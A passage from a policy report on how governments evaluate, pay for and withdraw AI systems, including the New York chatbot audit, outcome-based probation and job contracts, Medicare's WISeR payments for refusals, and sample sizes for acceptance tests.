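The city's technology office reported that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that the office had left some questions out of the calculation. With all users' questions included, accuracy for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. This range still relied on the office's own judgement of which answers were right.

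The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 of them clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Fifty of the 70 were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the office said that about 2% of all responses had received negative feedback. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many users were unhappy, because the office's counts everyone who clicked nothing as satisfied and the auditors' covers only the few who clicked.

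The office also examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer and found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23. The auditors got different replies when they repeated the same question or typed "nyc" instead of "NYC". The office's report for August listed no inconsistent responses. Officials had labelled the chatbot a beta test and had no plans to end that phase, so it never had to pass an evaluation.

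In December 2025, the auditors recommended that the office review whether to continue, change or end MyCity, the $100 million programme that included the chatbot. The office disagreed with all seven of their recommendations. A month later the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested cutting the chatbot. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

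This withdrawal is hard to put in one category. Mayor Mamdani gave poor performance and cost as reasons, but the poor performance had been public knowledge for 22 months, and half a million dollars was trivial next to a $12 billion budget gap. The change of mayor probably mattered most, since Mamdani had no reason to defend a project that Adams had championed. This fits the experiments in Section 3, in which new decision-makers were more willing to stop.

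### Chicago's gunshot sensors and Britain's prototypes

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones whose software picks out likely gunshots and alerts the police, by letting its contract run out. In August 2021, the city's inspector general reported that about 9% of the alerts had led police to evidence of a gun crime. This suggests that most alerts produced little for the officers sent to them, but it doesn't measure the system's accuracy, because someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive. Brandon Johnson promised to drop the system when he ran for mayor in 2023, and the city stopped using it in September 2024, over the objections of many council members.

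The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, dropped its projects much earlier, at the prototype stage. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reports that the department had shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes by January 2025. One of them, Aigent, summarised evidence for disability benefit decisions, much like the claims software in Section 1. Another, A-cubed, was meant to give job advisers quick access to guidance. The department had presented both as promising examples only two months before, along with Whitemail, a tool that scans letters to find vulnerable claimants. Whitemail stayed in use.

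A government spokesperson said that such trials are deliberately short and that not all of them should become permanent. This is a good policy, and half a dozen dropped prototypes may well be a sign that it works. However, Toth's report gives no error rates or reasons for dropping the prototypes, so other agencies can't learn much from the trials.

| System | Main reasons for withdrawal | From public warning to exit | Who ended it |
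|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS fraud decisions | Wrong accusations, legal challenge | Under 22 months, its whole time in use | The agency, under federal pressure and a lawsuit |
| Robodebt | Illegality, wrong debts | About 31 months | The government, facing a court case |
| Chicago gunshot sensors | Doubts about usefulness, public opposition | About 37 months | A new mayor |
| New York chatbot | Wrong answers, cost | About 22 months | A new mayor |
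| DWP prototypes | Not published | No public warning known | The department |

### How often the agency's own measurements led to the exit

In the survey by Redden and colleagues, government concern about effectiveness played a part in half of the cancellations. At most half, and probably far fewer, resulted from an agency's own measurements, because the category includes political concerns and officials can become concerned through news coverage.

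Governments cancelled 31 systems after putting them into use. Government reviews or legal challenges led to 18 of those cancellations, so agencies could have decided on at most 13 without either. Critical press coverage may have contributed to some of those 13.

Agencies were better at withdrawing systems they were still testing. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, software that predicts where burglaries will happen, from 2015 to 2019. It invited outside researchers to evaluate the trial and used their review in deciding not to continue. The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired SoKat, the survey-scanning tool in Section 1, before it went into production. Some British councils gave up software for checking benefit claims after finding that it made little difference to speed, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises reporting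 by The Guardian.

A pilot might be easier to stop than a live system because the old process is still running, so ending the pilot causes little disruption, and because nobody has yet had to defend the system in public. The difference may also be partly an illusion. Redden and colleagues relied on experts and published documents, so they could easily have missed an agency that quietly evaluated a live system, found that it performed poorly and switched it off.

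### What a buyer can repair without the supplier

An agency that finds a problem may prefer to repair the system rather than stop using it. If the supplier won't retrain its model or give the agency access to it, the agency can only adjust the model's outputs. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much such adjustments can achieve in *Fairness Theatre*. They studied early warning systems, which colleges buy to predict which students are unlikely to finish their courses. Advisers then contact the students the software flags.

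The researchers had 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario, from 2008 to 2023. They couldn't experiment on the supplier's live model, so they built a similar one and treated it as locked. They applied six published methods for making predictions fairer between groups and measured the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

Before any repair, the model wrongly predicted success for 56% of the international students who did not succeed, compared with 44% of the domestic ones. These errors are the most worrying because a struggling student whom the software doesn't flag never appears on an adviser's list.

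None of the six methods reliably fixed such gaps. Two hardly changed the results, and one of these altered only 23 predictions when adjusting for age and none when adjusting for gender or residency. Another made the groups' flagging rates almost equal by flagging about half of all students. At that rate, each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have had to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

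A fourth method almost removed the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised students who would succeed, but did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, because the measure on the college's dashboard improves while more students go without help.

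The researchers had set up the last two methods in a way that assumed the smallest group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. As a result, one method increased the share of struggling international students who were missed from 56% to 77%. When the researchers corrected the assumption, that method stopped changing predictions. The other narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but missed more struggling domestic students than before.

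A buyer in this position can decide how many students to flag and can move errors from one group to another, but it can't change the model's training data or inputs, where many of the errors begin. Some of the conflict would remain even with the supplier's full help, because it is mathematically impossible for a model to satisfy every common definition of fairness when groups succeed at different rates. The study didn't test a retrained model, so it doesn't show how much better the supplier could have done.

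Because the model was a replica and the data came from one college, the exact percentages won't apply to other systems. But the study is a good reason to be sceptical when an agency proposes to keep a biased system and correct its outputs in-house. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that give the buyer a right to retraining and a remedy when gaps between groups exceed an agreed limit. They also warn that audit rights often achieve little because the systems are complex and suppliers don't cooperate.

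### What the record leaves out

The most obvious gap is failures that nobody publicises. The DWP has disclosed very little about its use of machine learning to find fraud, according to Currie and Spring (2025), who studied it through other people's freedom of information requests. After one such request, made in January 2025, the ICO, the UK's information regulator, had to order the department to release a list of AI tools that the department already planned to publish.

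Any list of withdrawals also leaves out weak systems that are still running. Since 2021, the DWP has used a machine learning model to flag risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department admitted in 2025 that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". It was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, although those flags were less likely to be right. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model was still in use in April 2026 and had directly saved less than £5 million in three years.

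Based on its measurements, the department planned to retrain the model rather than withdraw it, and that may be the right decision. Staff review every request that the model flags, and the department says the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, but doesn't say what it was compared with. Savings of around £1.6 million a year could justify keeping the model if it costs £500,000 a year to run, but not if it costs £3 million. The department has not published the cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the savings justify keeping it.

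Some withdrawals are only partial. The DWP used to suspend payments automatically whenever its fraud software flagged a Universal Credit account. It dropped that policy but kept the software, as Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reported. A survey could reasonably count this as either a cancellation or a system still in use.

Governments have probably also dropped some systems that were worth keeping. Boston used an algorithm to plan school bus routes so that pick-up times would be fairer across neighbourhoods. The American Civil Liberties Union, which often criticises government algorithms, called the effort admirable. But the city hadn't consulted parents, and it abandoned the plan after they protested at the disruption. Redden and colleagues count Boston among their 61 cases, but their survey doesn't compare the withdrawn systems with the processes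 they replaced, so it can't show how many cancellations made a service worse.

Most of the evidence is old. Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases in 2020, before governments had chatbots like New York's, which itself dates from 2023. AI models have improved so much since then that these error rates are a poor guide to what a system bought today could do. A current model might well state New York's minimum wage correctly every time. But it would not have prevented the failures in Michigan or Australia, because officials there had chosen to average people's wages, and a more capable system could have applied the same bad rule.

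## Evaluations of contracts that pay for outcomes

Several of the governments described in Section 5 kept running systems long after outsiders had shown that they didn't work. Outcome-based contracts are meant to prevent this by tying some or all of the payment to measured results. Most of the evidence on them comes from job training and probation. These contracts did reduce what governments paid for poor results, but in the best-documented case the government still had to pay extra to end the contract.

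### The payment formula

A typical formula looks like this:

payment = *F* + *r*(*N* − *B*) − *D*

The supplier gets a fixed fee *F* plus a rate *r* for each verified result above a baseline *B*, the number the agency would expect without the supplier. *N* is the number of verified results, and *D* is any deductions, for example for late work. Many contracts also cap the total payment.

Suppose the benefits agency pays $1 million a year plus $50 for each extra claim settled correctly within 30 days, up to a total of $3 million. It receives 100,000 claims a year, half simple and half complex. The baseline is the 40,000 claims that officers settled in time without the software. The supplier has enough engineers either to improve how the software reads complex claims or to move simple claims to the front of the queue, but not both.

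| | Improve the software | Put simple claims first |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims settled in time | No change | +14,000 |
| Complex claims settled in time | +20,000 | −3,000 |
| Extra payment, $ million | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Supplier's cost, $ million | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Supplier's gain, $ million | −0.50 | +0.45 |

The supplier will reorder the queue. The agency could change this by paying at least $92 for each complex claim, but it needs to know the supplier's costs to calculate that figure. The baseline can also be wrong. If claims get simpler next year and officers alone could have settled 50,000 in time, the supplier collects $500,000 even if it contributes nothing.

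### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. Their explanation was that most jobs combine several tasks, and paying for one of them draws effort away from the others. In a simple version of their model, the supplier divides its effort between a task the buyer can measure and one it can't. The best rate to pay for the measured task is

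*α* = (*V*₁ − *kV*₂) / (1 + *R*)

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values to the buyer of one more unit of effort on each task. The supplier takes *k* units of effort away from the unmeasured task for each unit it adds to the measured one. *R* is larger when the measure is noisy or the supplier dislikes risk.

For the claims software, the agency might measure speed but not care in reading the medical evidence. Suppose a unit of effort is worth $50 on speed and $40 on care. If each extra unit on speed takes half a unit away from care, the best rate is $30 before the adjustment for risk. If it takes away 1.25 units, the best rate is zero and the agency should pay a fixed fee. A more precise measure of speed wouldn't help, because it changes only *R*. The agency would have to measure care as well, perhaps by having officers reread a sample of settled claims.

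### Job programmes

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the US government rewarded local training agencies for results such as the share of trainees who had jobs when they left the programme. The agencies had some freedom over when to record that a trainee had left. For example, an agency that needed 60% in work but had 58 out of 100 could wait until the next year to record that five unemployed trainees had left, raising its score to 58 out of 95, or 61%.

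Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies timed their reports to increase their awards, and that this had a negative effect on the programme's real goal. Cragg (1995) also found evidence that the programme's measures encouraged behaviour that didn't serve its aims.

Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* proposes detecting such behaviour by checking whether a measure tracks the true goal less closely once money depends on it. The paper's data from a public organisation fitted this pattern. An AI buyer could use the same test by recording a measure for some months before paying for it, and comparing it with a careful review of cases both before and after payments begin.

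The strongest study design comes from the Netherlands, where contracts for getting people back to work moved gradually from partial to full payment by results. Koning and Heinrich (2013) used this gradual change to compare outcomes under the two. They found that providers selected easier clients and gamed the rules in other ways, but that this had little effect on programme outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to get more readily employable people into jobs, but the jobs didn't last any longer. The multitask model predicts something like this when a contract rewards finding a job more than keeping it.

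The UK's Work Programme, which began in June 2011, used prices to try to discourage this kind of selection. The Department for Work and Pensions grouped unemployed people by age or type of benefit and paid contractors different amounts for different groups. It expected to refer 2.1 million people and pay its main contractors £2.8 billion, or about £1,300 per person. According to the National Audit Office's *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), the right price differences proved hard to set. If the price for a difficult group is too low, contractors "park" those people, giving them little help.

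The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* found in 2014 that, after a poor start, the programme was doing about as well as earlier schemes but worse than forecast. It had struggled to improve results for people who were harder to help. However, the department was getting similar results for less money and had reduced the risk of paying for poor performance.

The department had also signed the contracts before it had a robust way to check whether people had stayed in work, as Russell Webster notes in a summary of the auditors' findings. By July 2014 it was renegotiating with contractors, and the National Audit Office said it was unclear how much compensation the changes would require.

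### The probation contracts

In February 2015, under a reform called Transforming Rehabilitation, the Ministry of Justice handed the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders in England and Wales to 21 companies run by eight suppliers. The contracts were due to run until 2021-22 and cost up to £3.7 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019). Most of the money was a fee for completing specified activities, and the rest depended on whether offenders committed fewer crimes. A 2014 forecast put this second part at £0.9 billion, while the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2016) estimated it at £259 million.

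The activity fees caused the first problem. Within about two years, the companies had 16% to 48% less paid activity than expected, whereas the Ministry had modelled a fall of only 2%. The Ministry had also assumed that 20% of the companies' costs were fixed, but the companies reported 77%. If work falls by 30%, a company with 20% fixed costs can cut its spending by 24%, but one with 77% fixed costs can cut it by only 7%.

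The measures of reoffending caused a different problem. The Ministry counted how many offenders reoffended and how many new offences each of them committed, and compared both with 2011. The auditors' national figures, which include people not on probation, show how much had changed before the companies took over:

| | Early 2011 | Early 2015, when the companies started | Early 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
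| Share of adults who reoffended | 30.6% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Offences per reoffender | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The whole fall in the first measure, and more than half the rise in the second, came before the companies started. The 2011 baseline therefore rewarded and penalised them for trends they had not caused. The Ministry eventually agreed that the baseline was unfair, and in 2018 it moved the baseline for offences per reoffender to 2015-16 for 20 of the 21 companies. It kept the older baseline for the first measure, where it helped the companies. They had owed the Ministry £9.3 million for the first year's results, but with the new baseline the Ministry paid them £4.9 million instead.

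Reoffending data also took two years to arrive, so the Ministry had no full year of results until January 2018, almost three years into the contracts. It had nothing to compare those results with because it had abandoned or cut short its pilots. Housing, drug treatment and the courts affect reoffending too, so without a comparison nobody can say with confidence how much difference the companies made.

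### Why the Ministry paid to leave

By March 2018, the companies expected to lose £294 million over the life of the contracts, having forecast a profit of £269 million when they bid. About half of that loss was money the Ministry expected them to owe for poor results. In a narrow sense the contracts were working as intended, because poor results were costing the companies money.

But courts order probation, and a government can't suspend it while a supplier fails. The Ministry feared that the companies would withdraw services or go bankrupt, and that it would struggle to take over the work. It had already given them £88 million in interim payments and agreed to cover more of their fixed costs, at an estimated £207 million. This looks much like the soft budget constraint in Section 2, in which a funder keeps rescuing a project it would never have started.

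The Ministry then negotiated an end to the contracts in December 2020, 14 months early. The deal cost at least another £171 million, of which £43 million paid for better help for people leaving prison. Most of the rest was money the Ministry gave up by changing the baseline. Without that change, a deal would have been difficult to reach, because the suppliers might have sued if the Ministry had let them fail under the original terms. The Ministry avoided paying termination fees.

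The payment terms protected the Ministry's budget better than the service. Rescuing the companies and ending the contracts together cost at least £467 million more than the original terms required. The Ministry still expected to spend £2.3 billion instead of the original £3.7 billion, mainly because it was buying less activity and the contracts were shorter.

Deductions for poor service, which the Department of Veterans Affairs also relied on in its health record contract, had little effect here. From July 2015 to June 2017, the Ministry could have deducted about £7.7 million. It applied 29% of this, waived another 29% and let the companies reinvest the rest. It also had trouble enforcing quality because it had defined some services loosely to leave room for innovation.

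One supplier, Working Links, went into administration on 14 February 2019 with its three probation companies. The Ministry transferred their staff and services to another supplier the next day. It could do this because Working Links' owner had warned it four months earlier and other companies were already doing the same job. An agency with only one AI supplier has no other company already doing the work that could take over.

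Paying for outcomes makes a contract easier to leave if the agency can let the supplier stop work, as it could with an office chatbot. The supplier earns less as results worsen, so it may be glad to end the contract. If the service is essential, the agency has to deal with the supplier's losses, and the supplier can use a dispute over how outcomes are measured as leverage.

The auditors listed ten conditions that favour payment by results, and probation clearly met only two: an identifiable group of people and data for a baseline. Claims software would meet more of them, because the agency could see results within weeks and could compare the software with officers by assigning claims to each at random. But the software would still fail the condition that the government can tolerate the service failing.

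### Three ways to charge for AI

Suppose the claims software processes 10,000 claims a month, settles 8,000 without an officer and gets 7,200 of those right. The supplier then installs a new version that settles 9,000 without an officer but gets only 6,300 of those right. The old version's monthly bill is the same under each of the rates below.

| What the agency pays for | Rate | Bill for old version | Bill for new version |
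|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim read | $7.20 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Each claim settled without an officer | $9 | $72,000 | $81,000 |
| Each claim settled correctly | $10 | $72,000 | $63,000 |

Wrong decisions rise from 800 to 2,700 a month. They don't affect what a supplier earns per unit of use, and a supplier paid per resolved case is paid for them too. The supplier's income falls only if it is paid per correct decision, but this still encourages guessing, because a claim that the software has a 30% chance of getting right is worth $3 to the supplier on average. With a $40 deduction for each wrong decision, the supplier would gain from settling a claim only when the software is more than 80% likely to be right. The supplier would want a higher rate or fixed fee in return.

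Payment per use does make exit easier in one way. If the contract sets no minimum, the agency can reduce or stop its payments by sending the software fewer claims or none, without having to prove that the software failed. The other two methods also allow this, unless the supplier has asked for a guaranteed volume to offset its extra risk.

Businesses already pay for customer-service AI by the resolved case. Zendesk charges only for requests that its software handles from start to finish, according to CIO Dive. Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its chatbot, and can also count a case as resolved when the customer stops asking for help. That rule would be a poor one for a government, because someone who leaves with illegal advice may never complain. New York's technology office made a similar assumption when it treated people who clicked neither feedback button as satisfied.

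No government contract from 2025 or 2026 that pays for AI per resolved case is publicly documented, although public buyers get plenty of encouragement to buy this way, including federal advice to buy by performance. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* advises public buyers to pay for measurable outcomes and combine a short first term with performance-based renewals. Finkenstadt and Cummins (2026), in *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government*, are more cautious, saying that success depends on preparation and the institution's maturity.

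### Medicare's payments for refusals

The closest public example is WISeR, a US pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Doctors there who treat patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, must either get approval for certain procedures or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. Six technology companies do the reviews, using AI and human clinicians. Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026), but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money they save.

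The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, sets out the formula in CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*. For each refused request that qualifies,

payment = 0.25 × *M* × (1 − *d*) × *q*

*M* is what Medicare typically spends in the area when it pays for the procedure. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the procedure that Medicare refused on medical grounds in 2025, which serves as a baseline. The quality multiplier *q* ranges from 90% to 100%. For a procedure that costs $8,000 and had a 10% refusal rate, the company earns $1,800, or $1,620 with the lowest quality score, but it earns nothing for an approval.

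The company also earns nothing if it approves the request on a second try within 120 days, and must repay the money if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling the final payment, although it may advance half. This is a sensible way to handle corrections and much faster than the two-year wait in probation, but it catches only errors that someone challenges. If doctors and patients successfully challenged a third of wrongful refusals, the company would still earn an average of $1,200 for each wrongful refusal.

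CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes other safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the decisions. The company bears the cost of repeat requests, so careless refusals can lose it money. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company for poor performance. These checks matter more than the quality score, which can cut the payment by at most a tenth.

The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of any treatment the patient receives instead, so it can overstate the savings. If doctors stop requesting wasteful procedures, the companies will have fewer requests to refuse and will earn less, even though the pilot has achieved its aim.

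Human review also complicates payment for other government AI. If a person must check every adverse decision, a rule like Zendesk's would pay nothing for the cases the agency most needs help with. If the agency pays whenever an officer accepts the software's answer, busy officers who approve everything will make a bad system look accurate. It would be better to have someone with no stake in the payment decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. Section 7 covers how large the sample needs to be.

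WISeR started badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. One company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed only three days. CMS threatened to withhold payment from another, whose online portal was late, and questioned a third about its pattern of denials. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

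Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, goes further and describes widespread delays and denials of care, as well as reports of patient harm. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued for the records. The letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed, or whether the payment formula caused any wrongful refusals. The late letters and missing portal are more likely signs of poor preparation than effects of the formula.

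Ending the pilot has become a political question. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against a bid to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 left it running. If CMS or Congress does stop the pilot, Medicare can send the work to its ordinary contractors, which still review other claims.

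## Tests and milestones that decide whether a system stays

The Ministry of Justice waited almost three years for a full year of results from its probation contracts, and New York's chatbot never had to pass an evaluation. An agency can avoid both problems by writing evaluation milestones into the purchase. Each milestone is a test with a set date and a stated threshold, and the result decides whether the purchase continues. The test needs enough cases to distinguish a good system from a bad one, and a failure needs a consequence that the people running the project can't waive.

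### Five tests in order

The benefits agency could test its claims software in five stages, starting where mistakes harm nobody. The table assumes that the contract requires 95% accuracy and that officers working alone are right on 93% of claims. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Test | Measure | Threshold | Evaluator | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before the solicitation | Officers' accuracy, and hours per claim | None, since this sets the requirement | Quality-control staff | Drop the purchase if officers already do well enough |
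| Trial on held-back local claims | Accuracy on 150 claims | At most 12 errors | Independent evaluator named in the contract | One retest on fresh claims, then no purchase |
| Running beside staff, three months | Accuracy on live claims, and share it can't read | 95% accurate, at most 2% unread | Same evaluator | Three months to repair it, then the agency leaves |
| Limited live use, six months | Accuracy and officers' time, compared with claims handled without software | Accuracy no more than two points lower, 20% less time | Same evaluator | Decline the next option period |
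| Monthly checks for decline | Accuracy on 150 new claims | At most 12 errors | Quality-control staff outside the project | Second sample at once; after two failures, officers take the claims back |

For the baseline, the agency could draw 500 recent claims at random and have two experienced officers decide each one again without seeing the original decision. A third officer would settle any disagreement. With 500 claims, the measured accuracy will usually be within about two percentage points of the true figure. The agency needs to do this before the software arrives and changes how officers work.

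The held-back trial uses local claims that the supplier has never seen, because a high score on claims used to train or tune the model may only show that it has memorised the answers. The same problem can develop gradually if the agency returns a list of errors after each attempt and then reuses the claims, so every retest needs a fresh sample.

Next, the software processes live claims while officers decide them as usual and never see its output. This exposes problems that may not appear in a tidy set of old files, such as badly scanned letters or an overloaded database. The evaluator can save time by examining every claim where the software and the officer disagree, but should also check a sample of those where they agree, because both may be wrong.

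In limited live use, the agency randomly assigns claims to officers with or without the software. The probation contracts lacked this comparison. It also measures how officers behave, since a busy officer may accept a wrong answer that they would have caught working alone. To rule out a loss of two percentage points, the evaluator would need to check about 2,000 claims in each group. At half an hour per claim, the checking would take one person more than a year, so the agency should budget for it before signing.

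Software needs monthly checks because incoming claims change and suppliers replace their models. With the threshold in the table, though, software that is still 95% accurate has a 38% chance of failing at least one check in a year. Requiring a second failure on a fresh sample cuts that chance to under 2%. If accuracy fell to 90%, the rule would still have about an 80% chance of catching the drop within two months.

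### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the agency wants to tell software that is 95% accurate from software that is 90% accurate. It accepts a 5% risk of failing the better product and wants an 80% chance of failing the worse one, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is 0.95 and *p*₁ is 0.90. The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The numerator is 0.61. Dividing it by 0.05 gives 12.2, and squaring that gives about 150.

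Errors come in whole numbers, so no cutoff hits both targets exactly. If a product fails at 13 or more errors in 150, a 95% accurate product fails 4% of the time and a 90% accurate product fails 75% of the time. With a cutoff of 12, the failure rates are 7% and 83%. The contract should state the cutoff as a number of errors, because "95% accuracy" leaves the two sides to argue about sampling error after they have seen the score.

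This test gives the supplier the benefit of the doubt. The agency could instead make the supplier prove that its product is better than 90%, which takes about 183 cases. A 90% product would then pass 5% of the time, but a 95% product would fail 20% of the time. Section 2 found that wrongly dropping good software was the more expensive mistake when the possible benefits were large. That favours the first test while officers still make every decision, but the second is safer where a wrong answer directly harms a claimant.

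| What the agency wants to know | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Is accuracy 95% or only 90%? | 150 |
| The same, with a 5% risk of error in each direction | 290 |
| Is accuracy 95% or only 93%? | 820 |
| Is accuracy 95% for one group and 90% for another? | 340 in each group |
| Is a harmful error rarer than 1 in 1,000? | 3,000, with no such error |
| Does a harmful error occur in 1 case in 1,000 or 2? | 8,000 |

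A sample of 150 claims is too small to catch rare errors reliably. If the software makes a dangerous mistake on one claim in 1,000, there is an 86% chance that the sample contains no such mistake.

The agency can test fewer claims if it chooses them deliberately. Suppose one claim in 50 contains evidence of a terminal illness and the software misses that evidence 5% of the time. The software then misses one terminal illness per 1,000 claims. The agency would need to test it on 8,000 random claims to tell this rate from one twice as high, but on only 150 if it collected claims from terminally ill people.

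A random sample may include too few claimants from a small group to test how well the system handles their claims. If 5% of claimants need an interpreter, a random sample of 150 claims will include about seven or eight of theirs, and the agency would need a sample of about 3,000 to get 150. It can instead draw extra claims from that group. It shouldn't treat every low score as proof of bias, because if it tests ten groups separately, each with a 5% risk of a false failure, the chance of at least one false failure is about 40%.

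All these figures assume that the cases are independent and that the graders are right. If the agency takes ten claims from each of 15 clinics, and errors at the same clinic are even modestly correlated (0.1), the 150 claims carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. Running the same claim repeatedly also adds little information. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes an agent built on GPT-5 that always succeeded on about a third of tasks of a certain length and always failed on another third. If the graders decide 3% of claims wrongly, software that is 95% accurate will score about 92%.

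### What suppliers disclose

Testing on this scale is expensive, so an agency may hope to rely on the supplier's own figures. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks suppliers to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions, including how well the product performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies.

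Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. One supplier reported 90% accuracy from "internal testing" without describing the test. No supplier had used a public dataset. The suppliers were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 got the top score for that.

Suppliers often saw the form as advertising, and some feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to use the form to start a conversation, but to get their evidence from audits, pilots and testing.

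These answers were voluntary and mostly public, so suppliers might disclose more in a confidential bid, especially if the agency refused to consider bids without test results. But even if a supplier honestly reported a score of 90% on another city's claims, the benefits agency wouldn't know how the software would handle its own.

### What an outside audit found in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, uses the commercial platform TalentClue to search for candidates, and its staff then choose whom to put forward to employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

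Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men. There was a similar gap for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 and none for jobs paying less. The data included no one aged 55 or over, a group that made up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

Even this large dataset had only 285 records for candidates who declared their sex as non-binary or other. Staff shortlisted 3.5% of them, or about ten, compared with 11.9% of men. Galdón-Clavell considers a gap this large unlikely to be due to chance, but treats the finding as only indicative because the group is so small. An agency that cares about such a group needs to plan how to collect enough cases, because even a large dataset may not include them.

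The audit couldn't show what caused the gaps. TalentClue's supplier did not reveal how it matches or ranks candidates, Barcelona Activa kept no record of the search terms its staff used, and employers didn't report back on whom they hired. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience. A contracting officer could not have used these findings to prove that the supplier had failed to perform, because the staff's choices or the mix of candidates might have caused the gaps. For an audit to be useful in an exit decision, the contract has to require these records from the first day.

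The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting became rarer for everyone, but the gap also shrank as a share of the overall rate, from over a third to about a seventh. An audit of either year alone would have given a misleading impression of the other. This is a good reason for repeated checks, although Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm. The audit appeared about four years after its data ended and covered only fairness, so it would have been little help to an official deciding whether to renew.

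### What official review gates achieved

From 2001, UK departments put major projects through gateway reviews at up to six stages, from the first business case to the working service. A small team from outside the project spent a few days interviewing people and reading documents, then rated the project red, amber or green. A red rating called for immediate action but did not require the project to stop. The confidential report went to the senior official responsible for the project, whose reputation often depended on its success.

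The Office of Government Commerce estimated that its gateway reviews saved an average of 3% to 5% of a project's cost, but did not base this estimate on a comparison with similar projects that had no review. The National Programme for IT, discussed in Section 4, went through many gateway reviews and continued.

The Major Projects Authority took over such reviews in 2011 and worked with the Treasury, which could withhold approval for more spending. In early 2013 the Authority reviewed Universal Credit, a new benefits system that was struggling. The programme's own managers had not changed its direction, but the review led the Department for Work and Pensions to stop its plans for a national launch and redesign the programme. Universal Credit continued, though the National Audit Office reported later that year that the department had written off £34 million of software.

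The White House budget office, OMB, started TechStat sessions in January 2010, where senior officials met the managers of a troubled IT project, reviewed its data and agreed on what to do next. GAO reported in 2013 that most sessions had led to better management, and that some projects had been accelerated, cut back or ended. But the sessions had covered only a small share of the projects that agencies rated as risky.

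OMB said in 2011 that TechStat had saved almost $4 billion over the projects' lifetimes. GAO couldn't validate the figure because OMB provided no evidence that it had checked the agencies' results. Such savings are mostly planned spending that an agency no longer expects to make, so an agency can report a saving when it removes half of a project's functions, even if staff still need them and someone has to pay for them later.

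Both programmes probably helped some projects, but neither is strong evidence that review gates save money. The Universal Credit case suggests that reviewers have more influence when someone can cut off funding.

### The case for waiting

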